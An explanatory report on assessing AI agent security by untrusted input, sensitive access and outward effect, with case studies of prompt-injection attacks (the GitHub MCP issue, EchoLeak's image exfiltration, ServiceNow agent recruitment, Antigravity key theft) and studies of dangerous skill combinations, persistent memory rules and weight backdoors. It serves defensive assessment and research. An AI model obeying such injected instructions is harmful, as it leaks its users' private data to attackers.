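Tool descriptions are input too, because the program places them in the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. The maker of a weather tool could write a description that tells the model to do something with the mail tool. Such attacks seem to be rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined thousands of tools on each of four registries and found suspicious descriptions on 6, 2, 9 and 1 servers. Most were demonstrations of the technique. A hostile description adds little danger if the tool runs on the user's own machine with full rights, because a dishonest maker can do the damage in the code. It adds much more if the tool runs on the maker's computer, because the tool can then affect the user's files only through the model. A description should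 get the mark if its maker is a stranger or can change the wording after the review. The owner can remove the mark by reading the description once and keeping the agent on that version.

Whether stored memory has property A or B depends on where its contents came from. Saved notes can carry an attacker's text into a later session, and Brodt and colleagues count this persistence as a separate stage of an attack. The notes therefore have property A unless someone has checked them or the agent could write them only in sessions free of untrusted input. They also have property B if private data went into them.

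The model's own weights, the numbers that training produces, are the hardest case to classify. Someone who tampers with the training could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that experimenters have built such backdoors, often with high success rates. Even so, it is better to record the model's origin separately than to count the weights as untrusted input. Every agent has weights, so counting them would give every agent A, and the limit of two properties would become a ban on combining B and C. An internal coding agent that reads only vetted material would fail along with one that reads the open web. Matsuoka also treats backdoors in weights separately from injected text, because they require different evidence and different remedies.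 The drawback of leaving the weights out is that the count won't flag the risk of a tampered model in an agent with only B and C.

### Property B: sensitive access

An agent has property B if it can read information that would harm its owner or anyone else if the wrong person obtained it, or if it can operate a system where misuse would do serious damage. Mailboxes, medical files and production servers (the machines that run a live service) clearly qualify. Public encyclopedias and test systems filled with invented records do not.

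Whether the user's own prompt counts as private information, and so gives the agent B, depends on the product. Meta describes a research assistant that has only A and C and whose private information is limited "beyond the initial prompt", so Meta apparently does not count the prompt itself. That makes sense for a question about train times, but much less for a product that invites people to paste in contracts or describe their symptoms. The assessor should look at what users actually type and check whether the program adds earlier conversations, a profile or uploaded files to the context without the user asking for them. If it does, the agent has B even when the latest question is harmless.

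Neither rule sets a minimum value for private data. A first name is of little use to most thieves, but a name with a home city and an employer is useful to a scammer. Assessors should consider everything the agent could gather in one session, since an attacker needn't stop at one record. Some data are also valuable because they give access to something else, like the password reset emails in Willison's example. If an organisation wants to exempt low-value data, it should write down the threshold before the assessment begins, because otherwise each assessor will apply their own.

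Credentials are easy to misjudge when the model can't read them. In many designs, the surrounding program holds the token and adds it to each request, so the model never sees it, but the agent still has access to everything the token opens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may grant access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The assessor should therefore count everything the token allows, whatever its owner intended when issuing it. Keeping a token out of the model's sight still helps, because an attacker who takes over the agent can then use the token only through the agent's tools and only while he controls the agent. If the token is in a file that the agent can open, he can copy it and use it later from his own computer. In the worked example by Zhao and colleagues, the stolen item is a configuration file containing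 such keys.

### Property C: outward effect

An agent has C-send if information it chooses can reach someone not entitled to it. It has C-change if it can alter something that outlasts the conversation. Sending mail and posting to a public forum clearly give it C-send, and deleting a file or making a payment clearly gives it C-change, but many tools give both.

C-change covers anything from renaming a draft to wiping a disk, so it is worth recording how bad the change could be. A usable test is in the coding guide of *When Neither Side Confirms*, which counts a tool as destructive if calling it has an effect outside the conversation that is hard to undo. Its examples include deleting, overwriting, publishing, paying and running arbitrary commands, as well as sending, which belongs under C-send here.

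Assessors can easily overlook web requests, images and links, the channels that Willison warns about. All three can carry data out in the web address, so a tool that can open any web page has C-send as well as A, even if its maker describes it as read-only. An image sends the data without a click, because the user's browser fetches it as soon as the answer appears.

A link that the user has to click is slower and less reliable, but it should get the mark too, because users click on links that a trusted assistant gives them. It matters who composed the address. Meta would let its travel assistant open only addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that the agent built itself. Such an agent can still pass on a little information by its choice of address. Picking one of 1,024 fixed links conveys ten bits to anyone who can see all the visits, which is enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact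 about someone's health but far too little to leak the contents of a mailbox.

A search query goes to the company that runs the search engine. If the owner already trusts that company with such queries, and the tool returns only the results, an outside attacker receives nothing, so the mark is unnecessary. The mark is necessary if the tool also opens the pages it finds, or if the agent can search a site that an attacker runs.

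Writing to a shared file is always C-change. It is also C-send if someone who can read the file is not entitled to see some of the private data the agent can reach. Writing to a folder shared within one department might be only C-change until someone gives an outside contractor access to the folder.

The practitioner who commented on Meta's post asked whether C includes an agent's internal state, which matters more as agents acquire lasting memory. Read literally, Meta's "change state" would include it. Any assistant that remembers things, reads untrusted material and has access to private data would then break the rule, even if it had no other way to affect the world. When only the same agent reads the memory, working for the same user, it is more informative to label the stored notes A and B, as above, and count the agent's properties again for the next session. If other people or agents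 read the memory, the assessor should mark it as a shared file.

### The GitHub MCP server

Programmers keep code on GitHub in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, and can propose a change by opening a pull request. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated an attack on people who had connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. In the demonstration, a user with one public repository and several private ones asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public one. An issue that the attackers had planted led the agent to collect information from the private repositories and publish it in a pull request. The published information included the user's salary and his plan to move to South America.

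An assessor who had followed the procedure beforehand would have written something like this:

| Entry | Marks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues in public repositories | A | Any GitHub user can open one |
| Read private repositories | B | The server works through the user's own account |
| User's access token | B | It opens all the private repositories |
| Open a pull request in a public repository | C-send, C-change | Anyone can read the result |

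*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could reach the private material because the server acts through the user's account. The user had asked only about a public repository, so an assessor who judged by the task would have missed property B.

Willison described the server as a single tool that mixed all three properties, but it offers many functions. An assessor who lists the server on one line will correctly conclude that the agent has all three, but won't see which functions provide each one. If the assessor lists each function separately, they can see that a token limited to public repositories would have removed B and still let the agent do the requested task.

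Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching it. Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many choose to always allow a tool and stop watching its calls. The demonstration used Claude Opus 4. Newer models resist injection better, but switching to one would not change which of the three properties the agent has.

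### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own documents. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that let an outsider steal data from it by emailing an employee. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the two disclosed it in June, after a fix. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack only required the victim to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

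Copilot had property A because it searches the mailbox for relevant material, and anyone can send email to a mailbox. An assessor who asked only who can use the agent might have concluded that its input was safe, since only employees can talk to Copilot.

Copilot had property B through Microsoft Graph, the service it uses to reach an employee's mail, stored files, internal sites and Teams messages. Ravia adds that the attack could extract anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and the names of the user and the organisation.

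Copilot had C-send even though its makers gave it no function intended for sending data to outsiders. Its answers appeared in a browser, which loads any images an answer contains. Microsoft had foreseen this risk, so it stripped outside links from answers and let the page load images only from approved domains. The researchers found ways of writing a link that the filter did not recognise. They also found that one approved domain, part of Microsoft Teams, hosted a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser could therefore contact the attacker through Microsoft's own service. To discover this, an assessor would have had to list each approved domain as an output channel and check what the services on it could do.

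The attack didn't need C-change, so the lethal trifecta covers the case as fully as Meta's rule does. Willison (2025) described the outward channel as a link that the user clicks. Ravia's team began with such a link, then replaced it with an image that loads automatically. The agent gets the same mark for this property on either account, but the evidence matters because someone who had recorded only the link might have relied on the user's caution as a safeguard. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) records no use of the flaw by real attackers.

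### Whether two assessors would agree

Burke writes that analysts and researchers often use "lethal trifecta" for different sets of three properties. Besides Willison's three, he lists seven candidates: the power to alter other company systems, the pursuit of long-term goals without a person reconfirming them, self-improvement, speed beyond human supervision, unpredictable responses, unpredictable cost and superhuman persuasiveness. Two assessors could therefore both report that an agent "lacks the trifecta" after checking for different properties. Several of these candidates are also matters of degree. An assessor can look up whether an agent can send mail, but needs a threshold to judge whether it is too fast or too persuasive.

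An assessor can easily solve part of this problem by recording A, B, C-send and C-change separately and naming the rule he applied. Anyone can then recalculate the verdict under the other rule.

It is harder to say whether two people would give the same marks. No published study seems to have measured this for A, B and C. The nearest evidence comes from AgentStripes, which rates 40 features of an agent, such as whether its runs have a limit, and combines them into a level from 0 to 7. Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public agent projects, with three language models rating each project from a selection of its code and documentation.

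When a second panel judged the same dossiers, it assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases. In another comparison, covering 22 projects, the panel and most of the dossiers had changed, and only 11 levels matched. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 for the first comparison and 0.09 for the second. The team also tried a different rule for choosing the files in a dossier. In the nine projects where this made a difference, 23 of 54 safety ratings changed, compared with 6 of 54 between two panels that saw the same files. Whenever judges declined to rate a feature that the level depended on, the missing material was in the project but not in the dossier.

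These results suggest that assessors will disagree mainly because they have looked at different things, which is a good reason to agree on the inventory before anyone starts marking. But a shared inventory won't settle every disagreement. Judges within a single panel had the same files, yet they agreed poorly on one of the 40 features, whether the agent keeps untrusted input separate from its instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for this feature, against 0.85 for all features together. The figure doesn't apply directly to property A, which is the presence of untrusted input rather than a safeguard against it. But it is consistent with the impression from the borderline cases that A is the hardest of the properties to judge.

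The study has other limits. The judges were all Claude models, which probably agree with each other more than people from different companies would. The scheme's developers ran the test themselves, revised the rules after seeing results, and did not compare any ratings with a human's. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated the levels.

Human assessors could test their own consistency with little work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on agent security, had only one analyst classify the papers, so it could not report a measure of agreement. It recommends that future reviews have a second person independently classify a random fifth of the sample and publish the kappa, which measures agreement. An organisation with fifty agents could do the same with ten of them. The second assessor should draw up a new inventory for some of the ten and use the first assessor's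 for the rest, to find out whether the two disagree because their inventories differ or because they mark the same inventory differently.

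## Checking combinations across tools, sessions and agents

To count the properties of an agent with 20 tools, an assessor needs to mark each tool only once. Finding out which tools are dangerous together, so that as few as possible have to be removed, takes work that grows much faster with the number of tools. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, or 6,840 triples if the order of the calls matters.

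Marketplaces have a harder problem, because they can't know which products a customer will install together. Many now offer skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files that help an agent do a task, such as deploying a website. The marketplace ClawHub scans every skill and labels it clean if it passes. A collection of 13,598 clean skills forms about 92 million pairs and 419 billion triples, far too many to review by hand. Reviewing the skills one at a time is feasible, but by Spera's theorem it can't guarantee that two clean skills are safe together.

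### Skills that are harmless alone

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured how much more often agents act harmfully when they have a second skill. Each of their 150 cases paired a read-only skill that finds something, such as a device or an access setting, with a skill that can act on it. They counted a run as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target the first skill had found. Averaged over nine models, 0% of runs were harmful with neither skill or with only the finding skill, and 1.4% were harmful with only the acting skill. With both skills, 33.6% were harmful, even though the request was worded as an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to chain them.

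The formula for two permissions given earlier puts the interaction at 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0, or 32.2 percentage points. Part of this follows from the scoring, since an agent that lacks one of the skills can hardly find a target and then act on it. Models also differed widely around the average. With both skills installed, Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful action, while DeepSeek-V4 took it in 91.5% of runs.

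In *When Safe Skills Collide*, a control experiment by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) shows how much depends on the model. They directly asked six models to download and run a script, varying only the skills described in the prompt. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 11 with a pair of skills that together supplied the needed capabilities, and in 12 with an unrelated pair. The models had no working tools, so the test measured only what they were willing to do. A check of combinations can establish what an agent's installed skills allow it to do, but it can't predict how often a given model will do it.

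### How KnotScryer finds dangerous chains

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes KnotScryer, a program that searches a large collection of skills for dangerous chains. In one example, the skill gitlab-cli-skills inspects projects and issues on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the skill deploy-on-render installs and runs a project. An attacker can post a public issue with instructions to deploy the attacker's own project. An agent with both skills may then run the attacker's code on the user's machine, although neither skill is malicious.

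KnotScryer first summarises each skill from its instructions and scripts. The summary records the skill's inputs and outputs (including how sensitive the data are and whether they come from a trusted source), its operations and side effects, where its results become visible, and which trust boundaries the data cross, such as the one between the internet and the user's machine. Each claim in the summary has supporting evidence and a confidence score.

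The program then looks for handoffs, in which the agent takes an output of one skill and passes it to an input of another. It draws a handoff only if four conditions hold:

- Compatible: the second skill can use the type of data that the first produces.
- Observable: the agent can see the output. Data that stay in a skill's private state don't qualify.
- Controllable: the agent can supply the input, for example as text or as part of a command.
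- Evidenced: the summaries contain evidence that the output is observable and the input controllable. A guess from a vague description is not enough.

Most handoffs are ordinary work, such as passing a document to a skill that summarises it. KnotScryer therefore searches for paths that break one of four policies:

- Private data must not reach an unauthorised network connection.
- Content from the internet or a third party must not reach the agent's context or steer its task.
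- Code or commands must not reach a shell (a program that executes typed commands) or the agent's task execution.
- Manipulative content must not reach memory, configuration or other lasting storage.

To check the first policy, the search starts at every output that carries private data and follows the handoffs. It stops following a branch where something removes the sensitive content or where the user must authorise the step, and it reports a candidate chain if the data reach an unauthorised network connection. Each policy limits the path length and the number of candidates so that the search ends in reasonable time.

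The program then tests each candidate chain by putting an artificial marker at its start and replaying the recorded path to see whether the marker would reach the end. After that, a language model judges whether a plausible task could lead an agent through the whole chain. The model can confirm or downgrade a candidate but can't add one.

### The 612 chains

Li, Fu and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and it reported 612 chains. They tested every chain on an isolated network, in three agent frameworks (the programs that run the model and its tools) with three models each. In each test, they planted instructions in outside content that the chain's first skill would fetch, gave the agent a generic task that needed only that skill, and checked whether the agent also ran the chain's last skill. They allowed two attempts and counted a chain as exploitable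 if either succeeded.

On average, 79.2% of the chains were exploitable across the nine pairings. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw framework (51.1%) and highest for the same model in OpenCode (96.9%). The researchers attribute OpenClaw's better results to a gateway that handles some skill calls and to its protection against certain network requests. These features can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable in OpenClaw, at 92.3%.

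The researchers also staged one attack from start to finish. An agent had one skill that reads Outlook mail and another that sends email to anyone. The inbox held a message from the finance chief with contract amounts, and a phishing message that asked for audit-related mail and named the sending skill. The user asked the agent to check the mail and "handle what's needed", and the agent sent the amounts to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the request, the attack failed. This is a single demonstration, and the attacker knew which skills the user had installed, but the result is what we would expect from the lethal trifecta when C-send is removed.

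The 612 chains are weaker evidence against reviewing skills one at a time than they first appear. A second scanner, from Cisco, flagged at least one skill as unsafe in 522 of them and passed every skill in only 84 (labels were missing or incomplete for the other six). A user who refused everything Cisco flagged would have avoided about 85% of the chains. But that user might also have lost many useful skills, and would not have learned from the warnings which pairs to keep apart.

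### Label matching and its errors

The researchers compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods, tag-match and graph-only. Tag-match gives each skill coarse risk labels and connects every skill labelled as a source of risk to every skill labelled as a place where the risk could do harm. Graph-only connects outputs to inputs whenever the data types fit. Neither method checks whether the agent can see the output or supply the input.

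Both methods ran on a subset of 1,062 popular skills, because the full collection would have produced too many combinations. Tag-match still produced 829,462 connections and graph-only 1,047,207. The 1,062 skills form only 563,391 pairs, so both methods must have connected some pairs more than once, for example in both directions. The researchers tested 500 random candidates from each method in the three frameworks with the model GLM-5.1. The attack worked in 16.5% of the tag-match tests and 18.2% of the graph-only tests, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's chains with the same model.

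This comparison favors KnotScryer because its 85.6% comes from the 612 chains in the full collection, which had already passed a replay and a model's review. The simpler methods had neither check. On the popular skills, KnotScryer reported only 13 chains, all of which worked in at least one framework.

A fairer test used the same popular skills and removed one handoff condition at a time from KnotScryer itself. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, KnotScryer reported 126 chains, of which 40.0% worked on average. Without the requirement that the agent can supply the input, it reported 103, of which 33.2% worked. Both conditions filter out many false alarms.

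They also seem to discard real dangers. Forty per cent of 126 is about 50 working chains, several times more than the 13 that the full method reported. The gap is far larger for tag matching. If the random sample was representative, about 137,000 of the tag-match connections (16.5% of 829,462) would work in an average framework, and about 13,000 would work even in OpenCode, the most resistant framework, where 8 of 500 succeeded. Li, Fu and colleagues say that they can't measure how many exploitable chains KnotScryer misses, but their figures suggest that it misses most of them.

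A rule that checks only which properties are present will therefore raise many false alarms if people read it as a prediction that an attack will work, but as a screen it misses fewer dangers. KnotScryer is better for a marketplace that wants a short list of chains to fix first, though a pair of skills it doesn't flag may still be unsafe. Someone deciding whether an agent may run unsupervised has more reason to worry about missed dangers, so the cruder rule is the better starting point for that decision.

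The marks from the previous section are already less crude than tag-match's labels because they record whether the model will read a source's content and whether the agent can choose what a tool sends, which are two of the handoff conditions.

In a separate test of label matching, Wang and colleagues used fixed text patterns to detect eight capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network, in 1,520 ClawHub skills. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one. Two language models and a person reviewed 200 of the matches. For each combination, the person judged some matches valid. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all matches were real risks, with a 95%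 interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

The resemblance to the 16.5% and 18.2% in the KnotScryer study is a coincidence, since one study counted successful attacks and the other counted a reviewer's judgements. The reviewer saw the two models' verdicts and upheld all 159 on which they agreed, so the verdicts may have influenced him. Five of the 20 matches for the combination labelled "lethal trifecta" were valid, but this label covered access to credentials, file reading and network access, not exposure to untrusted content. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Willison's own three conditions work.

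### Combinations of MCP tools

The same problem arises with tools from MCP servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, by Zhao and colleagues, is the source of the counts of risky tools cited earlier. It covers servers from two public directories and one open-source list, but only those that a user can start with a single standard command. It uses the terms external ingestion, privacy access and network access for three roles that roughly match A, B and C-send.

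A language model read the descriptions of the 12,230 tools and marked 5,666 as potentially risky. The team then ran these candidates in a real agent program and confirmed a role for 1,062. Three people checked the model's judgements and agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, was 0.72), though correcting a proposed label is easier than marking a tool from scratch.

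The confirmed tools belonged to 370 servers, the 27.2% reported earlier. Only two of these servers had all three roles, so an assessor who checked each server separately for the lethal trifecta would have passed the other 368. But the sample contained 487 ingestion tools, 406 privacy tools and 190 network tools, which makes about 37.6 million possible combinations of one tool per role. More servers probably have all three roles, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to get, and others did not run.

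Zhao and colleagues built ten chains to see whether such combinations work. They formed nine by randomly pairing popular tools from different servers and took the tenth from a single Microsoft 365 server. They tried each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, which was set to run tools without asking. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a reader of work plans and a tool that creates folders in a music catalogue. The researchers concluded that a model is easier to lead through a chain of tools when their functions are related.

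They also tried one common chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) with seven models. Every attempt failed against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it does mean that a dangerous combination can go unexploited in an agent for a long time, until the owner switches to a cheaper model.

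### Combinations spread over several sessions

Memory lets a dangerous combination build up over several sessions. Suppose a research agent reads web pages on Monday and saves notes to a shared folder. On Tuesday another session, without web access, turns the notes into a staff handbook. On Wednesday a payroll assistant that can read salaries and send mail consults the handbook. An assessor who looks only at each session's own tools will find that none has all of A, B and C-send. But a sentence that an attacker put on one of Monday's web pages may have survived both rewrites, in which case the payroll assistant reads it on Wednesday.

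An assessor can find such cases by spreading the marks. They give A to every file or memory that a session marked A can write to, then to every session that reads one of these, and repeat both steps until no new marks appear. They then do the same for B. This is the closure calculation from Spera's model, applied to stored text instead of capabilities. It can overstate the danger, because a session may read a hostile page and save only a harmless number. The assessor can stop a mark from spreading wherever a person or a reliable program checks what goes into storage. Flow tracking, a defence that labels data as it moves, applies the same idea while the agent runs.

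Some stored text does harm without any model reading it again. Zhao and colleagues describe how an injected instruction could make an agent add a line to the file that runs whenever the user opens a new command window. Each new window would then fetch and run the attacker's script. Starting the agent with an empty context window would not help, because the computer would run the script without the agent. Zhao and colleagues leave testing this attack to future work.

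Matsuoka's threat analysis describes a scenario with a longer delay. Many agents in a company share a memory that contains a dormant rule: when a certain combination of topics appears, pass the rule on and delete every reachable file and backup. The agents behave normally for months. Then someone, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, sends a routine-looking email on those topics. Agents that can only draft text do no damage themselves, but they can pass the rule to agents with access to the company's cloud systems. An assessor who examined only the email, or only the agents that read it, would find little wrong.

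Matsuoka also shows how such a text can spread through two groups of agents when neither group could sustain it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each compromised agent passes the text to 0.5 agents in its own group and 0.6 in the other. Without contact between the groups, each round of infections would be half the size of the last, and the text would soon die out. With contact, each round is 1.1 times the size of the last, so the text spreads. In general, the growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these rates (its spectral radius), and early spread sustains itself on average if the factor is above 1. Matsuoka's own example, which also uses assumed rates, gives a factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 once the company isolates the agents from outside contacts and limits what they store. He found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went through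 the whole sequence, although experimenters have demonstrated the parts.

### Agents that recruit other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents have a feature called agent discovery, which lets them find each other and share work. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security firm AppOmni, found that an attacker could use this feature to make a harmless-looking agent act against its owner's interests (The Hacker News, November 2025).

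In Costello's test, one agent could read and summarise support tickets, and another could read, create and update records. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and submitted a ticket as that user. Its description told any agent reading it to first copy the contents of another ticket into this one, and to find other agents to help if it couldn't. When an administrator asked the first agent to work on the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

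The agents could do this because they ran with the administrator's privileges, not those of the user who had written the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the system.

The ticket-reading agent had A, and it had B whenever an administrator used it. It had no evident way to send data to an attacker by itself, but it gained one through the second agent. Copying text into a record looks like C-change alone, but here it was also C-send because the attacker could open the record. An assessor might have noticed that the second agent could read tickets too, and so had all three properties by itself. But an assessor who cleared the first agent because it only summarised tickets would still have missed the attack's entry point.

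Nobody had to connect the two agents deliberately. Agent discovery requires a model that supports it, and the agents must be in the same team and marked as discoverable. The standard models supported discovery, and publishing agents to the same chat channel met the other two conditions by default. An administrator could therefore create the combination by publishing one more agent. Administrators should check at least the whole team, since any agent in it may call on the others.

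ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in publicising the danger. But ServiceNow's reply confirms that the behaviour came from the settings, not from a bug that a patch would fix.

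Agents and skills can also influence each other without passing on any data or commands. Xie and colleagues tested whether a favourable report from a security-review skill would lead an agent to install a harmful skill. The report raised the average installation rate across five models from 1.1% to 83.9% of trials, though the rate with the report was only 25.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. An assessor who maps only how files and messages travel could easily miss this kind of link, because the reviewing skill passes on only an opinion.

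### Choosing the unit to check

Researchers disagree about which unit to check. Wang and colleagues check the set of skills installed together, Xie and colleagues check the path the agent takes through those skills, and Matsuoka checks the complete system of model, tools, memory and permissions. Checking paths is the most precise, but an assessor can see them only by running the agent, and a different model may take a different path. For decisions made before an agent goes into use, an assessor can choose between the units in this table.

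| Unit | What the check can find | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| One tool or skill | A tool that has all three properties by itself | Any combination of tools |
| One server or product | Combinations of its own functions | Combinations with another maker's tools |
| One session | Everything that meets in one context window | Text saved for later, and help from other agents |
| One agent over all its sessions | Text that returns through its own memory | Shared files and agents that it can call |
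| Whole deployment | Combinations across all known agents and stores | Unlisted links and agents outside the organisation |

The inventory should cover the whole deployment, but counting properties across all of it is usually too broad. Almost any company has some agent that reads the web, some private data and some way to send mail, so such a count would find all three properties and flag every agent. The assessor should use the full inventory to map the links through which one session, agent or store can influence another, carry the marks for A and B along those links, and then count the properties in each session. If one agent can call another, the caller's count should include the other agent's powers. Two agents with no link between them then remain separate, while the ServiceNow pair counts as one.

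Even this count depends on which links someone has written down. KnotScryer, for instance, does not track data that skills exchange through shared files or environment variables (settings that programs on one computer can read), because that data doesn't pass through the agent. People can also link agents, for example when an employee pastes one agent's answer into another. And an agent may email a customer whose own agent reads the message, so that no single company can see the whole combination.

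The drawing also goes out of date. A new skill, a shared folder or a changed default can connect two groups that were separate when the assessor approved them. Wang and colleagues built a checker that runs whenever a user installs a skill and compares the enlarged set with their ten forbidden combinations in under a millisecond. It is fast enough to run at every change, but it finds only the combinations on its list. Tracing the links between agents takes longer, so an organisation should repeat it at least whenever someone adds an agent, a shared store or a route between two existing agents.

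## Removing one property or controlling the flow between them

If an assessor finds A, B and C together in one session, the owner can remove one, have a person approve the dangerous steps, or let the agent keep all three and control which data may reach which tool. The right choice depends on what the agent is for, since a restriction that barely limits a travel assistant can make a mail assistant useless.

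### Three repairs for a mail assistant

Meta illustrates its rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises unread mail, searches older mail for context and sends replies. In the example, a spam message contains instructions to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta suggests a fix for each property.

Email-Bot can remove A by reading only mail from trustworthy senders, so the spam never enters its context window. It can then answer without supervision, but it ignores strangers, who send most of the mail that matters to a shop or a recruiter. Malicious text can still reach the bot through forwarded messages or stolen accounts.

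Developers can remove B by running Email-Bot without sensitive data, for example in a test environment. The spam can still take it over, but there is nothing to steal. This suits developers who are trying the assistant out, but not someone who wants their own mail answered, because the inbox is the private data. It also fails if the developers copy real messages into the test mailbox or leave a working password in it.

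Restricting Email-Bot to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft before it is sent, removes C. The assistant can still read everything and write replies, so the user loses less than with the other two fixes. Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest of the three to cut.

It is also easy to block external communication only partly. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could contain images from outside websites, and that opening a message made the user's mail program request them. An attacker could send data out in the image addresses, including links that let anyone download the user's files.

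### The travel assistant, the research browser and the internal coder

Meta's travel assistant needs A to search the web and B to make bookings, so Meta removes C with the two limits mentioned earlier: a person confirms each booking or payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has built itself. The user therefore can't leave it to buy a cheap fare overnight. It also can't put a date and destination into the address of a timetable page, which is a common way to query travel sites.

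Anthropic built a similar restriction into Claude's chat product, but Ayush Paul's attack, mentioned earlier, got around it through a small exception. The tool that fetches pages could open addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, but it could also open links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Paul claimed on his page that AI assistants had to identify their user by following alphabetical links to the right profile, one letter at a time. Each request revealed one more letter of the user's name to Paul's server. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched, which makes Claude safer but worse at following a trail of references.

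The research browser fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses (C), and it has to read the results to decide what to do next (A). Meta therefore removes B by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. The browser also tells the user how his data might be shared. Without those logins, it can't do research in places such as journals the user subscribes to or his company's documents.

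This repair fails if the sandbox blocks one route to private data and leaves another open. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. A hostile web page contained instructions to collect access keys stored in a settings file. The agent's file-reading tools could not open that file because it was on a list of files to ignore, so the model ran a command that printed its contents instead. The editor's default list of permitted websites included a public service that records whatever anyone sends to it, so the agent could also send the keys there. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the loss if the credentials are stolen.

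The internal coder writes and runs code across an organisation's systems, including some production systems. It has B and C, and Meta removes A with the author filter described earlier. People check the rejected material for false alarms. The coder can then make changes without asking each time, as intended. But it can't read a customer's bug report, an answer on a public forum or the documentation of an outside library until someone lets the text in. Forged author records and the review queue are both weak points. A reviewer who clears dozens of false alarms a day may also clear a real attack.

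### Changing properties within a session

An agent may need all three properties for a task but not at the same moment. For such tasks Meta allows the one-way switch mentioned earlier, from browsing with A and C to using internal systems with communication disabled. Suppose an analyst wants to compare competitors' public prices with her company's sales figures. A safe order would be:

1. The agent browses, with nothing private in its context window and no access to the sales figures.
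2. The surrounding program withdraws every tool that could send information out, including the one that fetches pages, and every tool that could change something.
3. The program opens the sales database for reading.
4. The agent writes its comparison, and the program displays it as plain text, without images or links.
5. The program ends the session before it returns any of the withdrawn tools.

If the program opens the database before it withdraws the tools, the agent briefly has the attacker's text, the sales figures and a way to send data out, and one tool call is enough to leak the figures. Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but the second step must also disable the agent's ability to change things (C-change). Otherwise, text from a web page that the agent read in the first step could make it delete the sales records in the third.

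The attacker's text stays in the context window after the switch. It can no longer make the agent leak the figures, but it can still make the agent misstate them or recommend the wrong supplier. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes mathematically when to withdraw tools. It models agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted, with a monitor that allows or denies each tool call. It compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys injected text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. A calendar assistant whose job is to tell strangers when its owner is free can pass this test, even though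 it discloses private data.

One of Dongol's examples is an agent that reads an untrusted email and a secret, and at some point locks its sending tool for the rest of the run. He considers three positions for the lock:

- After both reads. An injected call can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- Between the email and the secret. The secret is safe, but an injected call can still send whatever private data the agent had in memory at the start.
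- Before the email. No injected call can send anything.

Meta's switch corresponds to the middle position. A browsing agent can't use the early lock, because requesting a page can also send information. The switch is therefore safe only if the agent starts without B. A remembered conversation or a client's name in the prompt breaks that condition, and an attacker needs only one request to exploit it.

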